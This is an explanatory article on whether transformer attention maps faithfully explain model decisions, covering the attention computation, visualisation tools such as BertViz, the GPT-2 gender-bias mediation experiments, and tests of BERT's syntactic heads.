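# Attention maps as explanations of a transformer language model's decisions

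## What attention weights are and what a picture of them shows

Almost every language model in use today is a transformer, a kind of neural network. Attention is the operation in a transformer that moves information from word to word. For each word in a text, the network computes a set of numbers, called attention weights, that determine how much information the word takes from each of the others. An attention map is a table or picture of these weights for one text. Researchers have long used such maps to explain why a model produced a particular output, because the weights are easy to extract and each one links two words that a person can read.

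Whether a map can bear that use has been in dispute since 2019, and the dispute is still open. In July 2026 Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention that several small language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%, and found no clear gain in the models' predictions. (The weights were tiny to begin with, around 0.011 on average in two of the models, so the change was less drastic than the percentages suggest.)

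### From tokens to weights

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using information from other vectors, so the vector for "bank" ends up different in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan.

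Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and compute separate weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and gave the head the form it still has. Three learned matrices convert each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The names suggest a database lookup, in which the query is the search term, the key is a label to compare it with, and the value is the content filed under that label.

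For a token *i* the head then takes three steps. It compares the query of *i* with the key of every token *j* to get a score, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot in the score stands for the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and sum the results. The number $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Those numbers, the $\alpha_{ij}$, are the attention weights. For all tokens at once, the same computation reads

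$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values. The layer finally joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix.

Suppose BERT is given the text "the key rusted", where "key" means a door key, not a key vector. BERT adds a special token, [SEP], at the end of the text. In one head, the scaled scores from "rusted" to [SEP], "key" and "the" are 2, 1 and 0. A real head would also compute scores for "rusted" itself and one more special token, but this example omits them to keep the arithmetic simple.

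| Token | Scaled score | Exponential of the score | Attention weight | As a heatmap cell | As a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | dark | thick |
| "key" | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | pale | thin |
| "the" | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | nearly white | barely visible |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | |

The head's output for "rusted" is therefore 0.665 times the value vector of [SEP], plus 0.245 times that of "key", plus 0.090 times that of "the".

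The weights are shares of a fixed total, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If the score of [SEP] fell from 2 to 0, the weight on "key" would rise from 0.245 to 0.576, even though the match between "rusted" and "key" had not changed. A large weight means that a token scored high relative to the other tokens in that head, on that input.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes the attention weights more even. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and so a typical size of 8 for the 64-entry vectors that Vaswani and colleagues used. With vectors of that length, the scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0 before scaling, and a softmax over them would give [SEP] a weight of 0.9997. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided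 weights make a network hard to train.

### Drawing the weights

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2023) presents two common ways to draw attention weights. A heatmap is a grid with one row for each token that attends and one column for each token it attends to. The row for "rusted" would have a dark cell under [SEP], a pale one under "key" and a nearly white one under "the". The other method prints the text twice, in two facing columns, and connects the tokens with lines whose thickness or darkness shows the weight. Both drawings contain the same information, and tools such as BertViz produce them automatically.

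A reader needs to know a picture's conventions before interpreting it. In a heatmap of this kind, the rows sum to 1 but the columns do not, so a token that many others attend to appears as a dark vertical stripe. Some plots reverse the shading and use white for a weight of 1. In line drawings, small weights can disappear. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) note in *What Does BERT Look At?* that some weights in their figures are too low to see. A missing line can therefore represent a weight of 0.02, and many such weights can add up to a substantial share of the total.

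### BERT and GPT-style models

Much of the early work on attention maps concerns BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. Its base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 attention maps for every input. The large version has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 maps. Anyone who prints a single map from either version has chosen it from more than a hundred. For a passage of 128 tokens, each map in the base version contains 16,384 weights, and all of them together contain about 2.4 million.

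To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a mask token, and had the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. This means "rusted" and "key" can each draw on the other, whichever comes first. They also trained BERT to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. To adapt BERT to a particular task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an engineer adds a small output layer and trains the whole model a little further on labelled examples.

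BERT adds two special tokens, [CLS] and [SEP], to the text. [CLS] stands at the start of every input, and the output layer for classification uses only the final vector at that position. [SEP] separates two texts, such as a question and the passage that should answer it, and marks the end of the input. Both take part in attention like any other token. The large weight on [SEP] in the example is realistic, since many of BERT's heads put most of their weight there.

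GPT-style models predict the next token, and a model that could draw on later tokens would copy the answer. Before the softmax, the head therefore sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly 0, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. In "the key rusted", for example, the row for "key" always has a weight of 0 for "rusted". In a heatmap of such a head, the nonzero weights form a triangle, and the first token's weight on itself is always 1 because it has nothing else to draw on.

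### What happens outside the map

An attention map records one step of a layer's computation. It omits the value vectors, so a token with a large weight but a very short value vector may add little to the output. It also omits two other substantial parts of the layer.

An attention map leaves out the residual connection, through which a layer adds the output of its heads to the vector a token already had. The layer then rescales the sum, a step called layer normalisation. The old vector therefore passes through the layer without involving any attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, estimated how much this matters by measuring the lengths of the vectors that the layer adds together. In BERT-base, running on Wikipedia text, a token gives on average 97.1% of its attention weight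 to other tokens. Once the value vectors were counted, the share that came from other tokens was 85.2%. It dropped to 22.3% with the residual connection and to 18.8% with layer normalisation, though it ranged widely around that average, from 1.3% to 61.3%. Length is an imperfect measure, because a short vector can still change a decision, but the drop is very large.

The other part is the feed-forward network, a small network that processes each token's vector separately after the attention heads have mixed information between tokens. In BERT-base it has about 4.7 million parameters per layer, against about 2.4 million for all the attention heads together. It moves nothing between tokens, but it can change how much one token influences another, because the vector it receives is already a mixture and it can strengthen some parts of that mixture and weaken others. In a follow-up, *Analyzing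 Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) computed maps of influence before and after this step and compared how they ranked the pairs of tokens. On a scale where 0 means an unchanged ranking and 1 means no correlation, the feed-forward networks scored 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. They also found that the residual connection and normalisation that follow tend to undo part of the change.

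Column labels in an attention map are harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, the column labelled "key" stands for the word "key" and its position. By the eighth layer, the vector at that position has been mixed with information from other positions seven times, so the label identifies only the position, not what the vector represents.

### How maps became explanations

People were reading attention weights as reasons before the transformer existed. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio built a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word after another, to translate English into French (*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, 2014). Earlier recurrent translation networks encoded the whole English sentence as one fixed-length vector, which made their translations of long sentences worse. The new network instead computed a weight for every position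 in the English sentence before producing each French word.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) plotted attention weights as grids, with English along one axis and French along the other. The grids looked like the word alignments that translation researchers already used. Most of the strong weights lay on the diagonal, but where French reverses the word order, as in "zone économique européenne" for "European Economic Area", they ran in the opposite direction. According to the paper, the plots show which source positions "were considered more important" for each French word.

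Researchers started with translation, where they could compare attention maps with a reference. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed its maps next to a reference alignment, though *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, concludes that attention captures alignment only "implicitly but imperfectly". When researchers began using the maps for classifying reviews or medical notes, they had no such reference, because nobody has a correct list of the words a network should use when it calls a review negative. Researchers remained confident in the maps anyway. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues as typical of the field: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Vaswani and colleagues had also listed more interpretable models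 as a possible side benefit of the transformer.

### Three questions people put to a map

Part of the later quarrel comes from people asking different things of the same picture.

Someone might ask what a single head does, and suspect that it links verbs to their subjects. One map with a strong line from "rusted" to "key" could be a coincidence, so testing this requires many sentences and, ideally, altering the head to see what the model can no longer do correctly.

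Attention maps can be used to study what a model has learned, for example whether BERT has picked up English grammar from raw text. If grammatical relations can be read off the maps, the information is in the model, but the model may not use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, likewise stresses that probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, can succeed on information that plays no part in the output.

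The question of why the model produced a particular output concerns a single input and the whole path from its tokens to the result, including the residual connections, the feed-forward networks and every other attention head.

It is easy to confuse what an attention head does with why the model made a decision. Suppose a customer writes that "the key rusted", and a classifier files the message under damaged goods. An analyst knows of a head that links verbs to subjects, prints its map, sees the line from "rusted" to "key", and reports that the classifier relied on the word "key". The analyst may be right that the head links verbs to subjects, but has no evidence yet that the classifier's decision depended on "key".

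Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that much of the literature aims to explain a model's output, usually by listing the input tokens that mattered most, and that attention is the wrong tool for this. An attention weight describes one point in the computation, where the vectors may already combine information from several tokens. Other methods follow the entire path from input to output. Bastings and Filippova still consider studying what attention heads do a perfectly justified research goal.

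### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation of a model's output plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at that output. These two qualities have little to do with each other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

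People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though none of the highlights would be a true account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement and human labels. By that rule, the translation maps' agreement with a reference alignment shows only that the maps are plausible.

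Conversely, a model may work in a way that no person would, and a faithful explanation of it will then look strange, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

Researchers agree less on how to establish faithfulness than on how to define it. A common approach is to alter the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Erasing the tokens ranked highest should change the output, while erasing those ranked lowest should not. Madsen and colleagues add that the altered input must be of a kind the model was trained on. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can pass every such test, and propose assessing how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

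### Gradients and leaving a token out

To check an attention map, researchers need another estimate of how much each token matters to the output. Two such estimates are common. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's output on the text $x$, such as the probability of "negative", and $x_i$ is the input vector for token *i*.

$$\text{gradient}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert, \qquad \text{leave-one-out}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without token } i)$$

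The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the token's vector changed very slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every token. Leaving a token out is a cruder method but easier to understand, since it only involves deleting the token, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. For a text of *n* tokens, this takes *n* + 1 runs.

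Neither leaving words out nor computing gradients is a definitive measure of a word's importance. Consider a toy classifier that gives a review 4 points for "awful" and 4 for "dreadful", subtracts 1, and converts the total *s* into a probability of "negative" with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A review that contains both words scores 7, which gives a probability of 0.999. Deleting either word lowers the probability by only about 0.05, to 0.953, but deleting both lowers it to 0.269. The two words together determine the classification, yet each seems almost irrelevant when tested alone. The gradient understates their importance even more. It is about 0.004 with respect to the presence of either word, because the curve is nearly flat close to a probability of 1. A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, but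 someone has to decide what counts as empty.

Deleting words can also mislead, because the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change more because the input is odd than because the missing word was important. Models can also stay confident when the remaining text is nonsense, as Zhao and colleagues note.

So when attention disagrees with one of these measures, that doesn't necessarily mean attention is wrong. Jain and Wallace, who compared it with both, concede that neither measure is enough to interpret a network. They used them because each has a known meaning with respect to the output. An attention weight also has a clear meaning, as Clark and colleagues say in its favour. It is the share a token gets when a head computes the next vector for another token, and it has that meaning only within the head.

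## BertViz: three views of attention, and a test for gender bias

The translation network that Bahdanau and colleagues built in 2014 had one attention map for each pair of sentences, which fits easily on a page, but BERT-Large has 384 for every input. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center presented BertViz, a free tool for browsing all of them, and used it to look for gender bias in a language model. A year later, Vig and a larger group altered the attention weights for the same kind of sentence to see what would change, so this is a rare case where we can check an interpretation of attention maps against experimental results.

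### Jones's viewer

By 2019 heatmaps had spread from translation to other tasks, such as summarising a text or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Line drawings were also common. Most of these displays were designed for a single table of weights.

In 2017 Llion Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper, wrote a viewer for models with many attention heads. It draws the attention weights as lines, gives each head its own colour, and overlays all the heads of a layer. Coloured strips on the words summarise how much weight each word has in each head. The overlay works well for two or three heads but is hard to read with all of them switched on, because one layer of BERT-Large has 16 × 400 = 6,400 weights to draw for a 20-token sentence. The viewer also shows only one layer at a time.

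Jones had written the viewer for translation models, which have one network for the source text and a second for the output. Vig adapted it to BERT and to GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and added two displays.

### The head view and the model view

BertViz's head view is adapted from Jones's display. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and can select a token to show only the lines that start from it. For BERT, which often receives two sentences at once, a filter can show only the lines from the first sentence to the second.

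This view helps show what a head does. Given the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one GPT-2 head links each word to the word before it. Vig found other heads that pick out the items of a list, the parts of an acronym, the names of people and places, or closing brackets or quotation marks. The list and acronym heads behaved similarly on other inputs, but Vig gave no counts, so these descriptions are closer to informal observations than to measurements.

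The model view helps users decide which head to open in the head view. It is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head, and every cell contains a thumbnail of that head's line drawing. The words are too small to read, but the shape of the pattern is visible, and clicking a thumbnail enlarges it. A head that attends to the previous word appears as parallel slanting lines. In many of GPT-2's thumbnails, all the lines converge on the first token, which Vig interpreted as a "null" pattern.

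Vig's example for the model view is paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Heads that connect the two sentences should matter for this task. They are easy to spot because their lines run from each sentence to the other and cross in the middle, which gives the thumbnail a cross-hatched look. Head 0 in BERT's layer 3 has this pattern for "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". (BertViz counts layers and heads from 0.) But the map came from BERT as Devlin and colleagues had released it, before anyone had trained it to detect paraphrases. It shows that BERT has a head that compares sentences, but not whether a paraphrase detector would rely on that head.

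### The neuron view

Unlike the previous two views, the neuron view shows how the attention weights are computed, for one selected token at a time. From left to right, it displays the token's query vector, the key vector of every token it can attend to, the entry-by-entry product of query and key, the sum of those products, and the attention weight after the softmax. Vig used models whose query and key vectors have 64 entries, and calls these entries neurons. Each entry appears as a thin coloured cell, blue if positive and orange if negative, with stronger colours for larger magnitudes.

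The entry-by-entry product is the most informative column because it splits the score into 64 parts. If one part is large for "key" and small for every other token, that part is why the head attends to "key".

Vig used the neuron view to examine head 10 in GPT-2's layer 1. In the head view, this head had seemed to spread its attention roughly evenly over the earlier words. The neuron view showed that the weights fall steadily with distance, which is hard to judge from the thickness of lines. The query vectors were nearly the same for every token except the first, and only a few of the 64 vector positions produced the decline.

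These two observations nearly explain the head's behavior. If the query is always the same, the score depends only on the key, and a key with a few entries that grow along the text will give later tokens higher scores. GPT-2 blocks attention to tokens after the current one, so the most recent tokens always get the highest scores. The head would not need to compute a distance. If the score falls steadily with each step back, the softmax reduces the weight by the same factor each time. For example, if the scaled score drops by 0.5 per step, each weight is 61% of the one after it, and a token five steps back gets about 8% of the weight of the nearest.

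Vig concluded that the pattern was largely independent of the text's content. That is probably right, but similar queries alone don't establish it, because the keys could still vary with the words. Vig also suggested that altering those few positions would give the model a longer or shorter window, perhaps longer for a scientific text than for a children's story, but did not test this.

### The doctor and the nurse

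For the bias example, Vig gave the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, two prompts that differ by one word: "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and "The doctor asked the nurse a question. He". The model completed each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token. It continued "She" with "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about.'" and "He" with "asked her if she ever had a heart attack." "She" most naturally refers to the nurse, who is answering a question, and "He" to the doctor, who is asking one.

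Vig then found a head whose lines appear to show coreference, the link between a pronoun and the noun it stands for. This head puts a large weight on "nurse" when the pronoun is "She", and more weight on "doctor" when it is "He".

This comparison is fairly clean. The two prompts are identical up to the pronoun, so word order can't explain the difference. GPT-2 computes each token's vector without using later tokens, so the vectors for "doctor" and "nurse" are the same in both runs. Only the pronoun differs, and the head's attention changes with it as a stereotype would predict.

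The comparison doesn't show whether this head affected what GPT-2 wrote. Vig showed the one head that fitted, but there are 143 others, and some of them might link "She" to "doctor". GPT-2 might also have learned that "He" and "asked" go together in stories about doctors, and have produced the same sentence whatever this head did. In that case, the biased-looking attention map would not explain the biased text. The example also uses only one pair of occupations.

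Vig seems to have grown more careful about this. In an earlier account of the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), Vig inferred that the model is "heavily influenced by its perception of gender associated with words". The later paper omits that sentence and adds, citing Jain and Wallace, that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions. The earlier account had already listed measuring how attention affects a model's predictions as future work.

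### Changing the weights

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) carried out such an experiment in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Their method comes from research on cause and effect, where the standard example is a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the part that does not. In the GPT-2 experiment, the change of pronoun corresponds to the drug and an attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

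The sentences came from Winobias and Winogender, two collections that researchers use to test for gender bias in coreference. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. Vig and colleagues did not let the model write freely. They computed the probability it gave to each of the two continuations, took the ratio, and measured how much the ratio changed when they changed something in the model or the text:

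$$y = \frac{p(\text{was screaming})}{p(\text{was caring})}, \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{y_{\text{after the change}}}{y_{\text{before}}} - 1$$

They then ran each sentence under four conditions. The ratios in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Pronoun in the text | Attention weights of the head | Ratio *y* | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | those computed for "she" | 0.500 | (starting point) |
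| he | those computed for "he" | 0.625 | total effect: 0.25 |
| she | those computed for "he" | 0.550 | indirect effect: 0.10 |
| he | those computed for "she" | 0.575 | direct effect: 0.15 |

The indirect effect measures the head's influence on the ratio. The researchers leave "she" in the text and replace only one head's attention weights with the weights it would have had for "he", so any change in the ratio must come from those weights. Although a patient can't both take a drug and not take it at the same time, a model can process the same sentence with and without the change.

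The total effect on the Winobias sentences was larger in the larger models:

| Model | Attention heads | Sentences kept, of 160 | Total effect, sentences kept | Total effect, all 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 72 | 61 | 0.118 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 87 | 0.249 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 99 | 0.774 | 0.474 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 94 | 0.751 | 0.427 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 101 | 1.049 | 0.660 |

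For their main results, Vig and colleagues removed every sentence with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. If the 87 sentences left for GPT-2 small were three quarters of the positive cases, then about 44 of the original 160 had gone against the stereotype. This selection raises the average, and even a GPT-2 with random weights scored 0.07. The effect remains without the filter, but in GPT-2 small it is less than half as large. It correlated only weakly with real employment statistics, between 0.17 and 0.26 on the two collections.

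Most of the effect passed through attention. In every version except the distilled one, overwriting the attention weights of all heads together had a larger effect than changing the pronoun while holding the weights fixed. The rest of the effect did not depend on changes in the attention weights. For instance, the vector for "he" may make "was caring" less likely no matter which occupations came before.

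In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues matched the effect of overwriting all 144 heads by overwriting only 10. They chose these one by one, each time adding the head that increased the effect most, and the first six were all in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so in the figure for all 144 they partly cancel the heads that increased it.

One of the three heads with the largest indirect effects was head 10 in layer 5, which Vig had picked out by eye in 2019. In the example that Vig and colleagues drew, it attends directly to the stereotypical noun. This is about as good a result as visual inspection could produce. The other two heads are easier to miss or misread. Head 8 in layer 5 attends to the words just after the stereotypical noun, so a reader looking for a line from "she" to "nurse" would pass over it. Head 6 in layer 4 attends to the noun that goes against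 the stereotype, so someone who opened that map first could have presented it as evidence of an unbiased model.

Unlike the picture, the experiment showed that head 10's attention weights affect which continuation GPT-2 favours, on average over the selected sentences. Explaining why GPT-2 wrote about a heart attack in one particular text would require the same intervention on that text.

The results for BERT were less consistent. BERT fills in masked tokens, so there is no single natural way to calculate the probability of a continuation of several words, and Vig and colleagues tried six. BERT-Large's total effect ranged from 0.303 to 0.950 depending on the method, and the effect was concentrated in a few heads with only some of the methods.

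They also looked for bias outside the attention weights, with simpler prompts such as "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. This time they overwrote entries of the vector at the occupation word instead of attention weights. In GPT-2 small, overwriting about 4% of the entries was enough to reproduce the whole effect, and more than half of those entries were in the word vectors that enter the network or in the first layer after them. A bias already in the vector for "nurse" does not show up in an attention map.

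### AttViz and exBERT

*AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) shows only the diagonal of each attention map, which is the weight each token gives to itself, and leaves out the links between tokens. Škrlj and colleagues treated this weight as a possible sign of the token's importance. The tool displays it along the text, together with averages over heads and the model's probability for each class. In one example, a BERT classifier classified a news segment as business, and "trillion" and "uk" had high values. The display is easy to read because it gives each token one number per head. But the diagonal holds less than 3% of BERT-base's attention, according to measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues, and Škrlj and colleagues did not test whether it reflects a token's importance. They also noticed that the first token tended to stand out whatever it was.

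Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *exBERT*, were more worried about the labels on an attention map, which become unreliable in deeper layers. Their tool therefore combines an attention display with a search. When the user selects a token, exBERT finds the 50 vectors most similar to that token's in a grammatically annotated reference text. Hoover and colleagues masked the word "escape" in a sentence about a girl who runs to a pub to escape the din of the city, and used *The Wizard of Oz* as the reference text. In an early layer, the vectors most similar to the masked position belonged to punctuation and words like "the". By layer 6 they were mostly verbs, although the masked word was hidden from BERT. The search shows more about what BERT has learned than AttViz or BertViz can, and Hoover and colleagues warn that reading attention patterns without knowing what the vectors contain can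 lead to wrong conclusions.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

BertViz is still in use, but updates are infrequent. piwheels' *bertviz* page lists five releases between February 2021 and April 2022, ending with version 1.4.0. The current version is 1.4.1. The *BertViz* page on Ecosyste.ms, a software catalogue, last synced its main record in April 2025, and that record shows the latest code change in August 2023. A later entry on the same page lists a change in January 2026.

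Vig describes the tool's practical limits on its download page, PyPI's *BertViz*. The tool works best on short texts. With long texts or large models it becomes slow, and some displays crash in Google's hosted notebooks. This happens because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. BERT-base has 14,400 weights for a text of 10 tokens and 36 million for a text of 500. Users can keep the display responsive by restricting it to a few layers, but then they again have to know where to look. The neuron view needs the query and key vectors, which ordinary model code does not return, so it runs only on the modified copies of BERT, GPT-2 and the BERT variant RoBERTa that come with the tool. Vig also warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain a prediction, and refers readers who want to know how the input affected the output to other tools.

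A more basic obstacle is that most models now run on code that never produces an attention map. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that the basic method slows the model down by writing the full table of weights to memory, which faster methods avoid. FlashAttention, for example, works through the text in small blocks. For each block it computes the scores, adds their exponentials to a running total and the weighted value vectors to a running sum, and discards the scores. Dividing the sum by the total at the end gives the same output as the basic method, but the whole table never exists.

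So the fast code generally does not return the weights. Transformers, the Hugging Face library through which BertViz loads most models, uses a fast method by default. Anyone who wants the maps usually has to switch to the basic method, called "eager", which is slower and uses more memory. In a forum thread, *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user of the speech recogniser Whisper wanted faster attention but also needed a timestamp for each word, which seemed to work only with the eager method. The code that returns the weights can also break while the model keeps running. In version 5 of the library, the image-and-text model CLIP briefly stopped returning its attention weights, until a developer restored them in SemanticDiff's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*.

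The eager method uses very little memory for a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, but the map of a single head for a text of 100,000 tokens would have 10 billion entries and take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each.

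## Which of BERT's 144 heads follow grammar

Vig described attention heads by eye, but Clark and colleagues measured how often each of BERT-base's 144 heads linked a word to its grammatical partner. They used newspaper text in which annotators had already marked the grammar of every sentence. A few heads make these links very reliably. Others would look just as grammatical in a picture but hardly do better than a rule such as "always pick the next word".

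### Treating a head as a classifier

The annotation follows dependency grammar. Every word except the root of the sentence depends on one other word, its parent, and each such link has a name. In "the tenant replaced the doorknob", "doorknob" depends on "replaced" as its direct object, and the second "the" depends on "doorknob" as its determiner. (Linguists also call the parent a head, which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

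For each word in an attention map, Clark and colleagues took the other word with the largest weight as the attention head's prediction and checked it against the annotation. They ignored [CLS] and [SEP], which made little difference to most heads' accuracy. They also tested each head in both directions, from dependent word to parent and from parent to dependent word. The heads received no extra training, so they could not have learned the relations from the annotation.

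BERT splits about 8% of the words in this text into several tokens, so the token weights first have to be merged into word weights. The weight to a split word is the sum of the weights to its pieces, and the weight from a split word is the average of the weights from its pieces. Suppose BERT splits "doorknob" into "door" and "knob", and the second "the" gives 0.30 to "door", 0.25 to "knob" and 0.35 to "replaced". Without merging, the guess would be "replaced". After merging, "doorknob" has a weight of 0.55, so the guess is correctly "doorknob".

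A head's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it follows grammar, because word position predicts many grammatical relations in English. A determiner often stands directly before its noun, so a head that always attended to the next word would find many nouns. Clark and colleagues therefore compared the heads with a fixed-offset baseline, which picks the word at whatever fixed distance works best for each relation. For direct objects, the baseline looks for the verb two places to the left of the object. This works for "replaced the doorknob" but fails for "replaced the old doorknob".

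| Relation | Example, with the parent second | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | "doorknob", "replaced" | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner | "the", "doorknob" | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Passive auxiliary | "was", "replaced" | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Object of a preposition | "door", "in" | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Possessive | "her", "key" | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
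| Subject | "tenant", "replaced" | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Adjective | "old", "doorknob" | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun modifier | "kitchen", "door" | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Head 8-10 finds the verb for 86.8% of direct objects, more than twice as many as the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, so it must respond to something besides position. The result for determiners is just as strong. For noun modifiers, the best head, 4-10, beats always picking the next word by only 0.2 percentage points. A map of this head on "kitchen door" would still often show a bold line from "kitchen" to "door", which a reader could easily take as evidence that the head follows grammar.

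Head 4-10 does more than attend to the next word, though. For passive auxiliaries, the best fixed rule is also to pick the next word, but the head is right twice as often as that rule.

Grammar in BERT's attention is spread over many heads, each of which handles a few relations. No single head parses whole sentences. The best one finds the grammatical parent of 34.5% of all words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the word to the right.

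The heads also don't always follow the annotators' conventions. In "the tenant's key", the annotation links "tenant" to "key", but in head 7-6 the "'s" attends to "key" instead. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, which seems fair, though it raises the score. They took the mismatch as a sign that BERT had learned the relation from raw text rather than copying a human scheme.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, calls a head syntactic only if it does at least 10% better than always guessing the most frequent relative position. If that means ten percentage points, BERT has such a head for four of the nine most common relations that Clark and colleagues list: determiners, subjects, direct objects and objects of prepositions. They added five other relations to their table because heads do well on them, and they say that BERT only slightly improves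 on the baseline for many others.

### The best of 144

Each accuracy in the table is the best among 144 heads, or among 288 candidates if both directions count, and picking the best partly selects for luck. If every head had a 40% chance of finding the right word, with independent errors, the best of the 144 would score about 53% on a relation that occurs 100 times in the test text and about 41% on one that occurs 10,000 times. Determiners and direct objects are common in newspapers, so luck can't explain their gaps of more than 40 points, but it could easily explain a gain on a rare relation.

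Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT-large, but used different text and ignored the direction of the link. The best head found 86.4% of direct objects, very close to the result for BERT-base, while guessing the most common relative position found 40.5%. For adjectives, the figures were 84.0% and 78.7%. In a copy of BERT-large with random weights, the best head found only 12.9% of direct objects, so training must have produced the pattern.

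Accuracies for rare relations can rest on very few examples. Htut and colleagues tested a BERT-large that had received further training on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reported that its accuracy on clausal subjects, as in "that she left surprised him", rose from 48.1% to 63.0% after this training. But every accuracy they give for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, so the test text probably had only 27 clausal subjects. The improvement then amounts to four of them, which is weak evidence when there are 384 heads to choose from.

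In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) object that researchers often score a head's role by averaging over sentences, without measuring statistical significance. They propose using the same score for all roles and applying a hypothesis test to it. A simpler safeguard is to choose the head using half of the sentences and report its accuracy on the other half.

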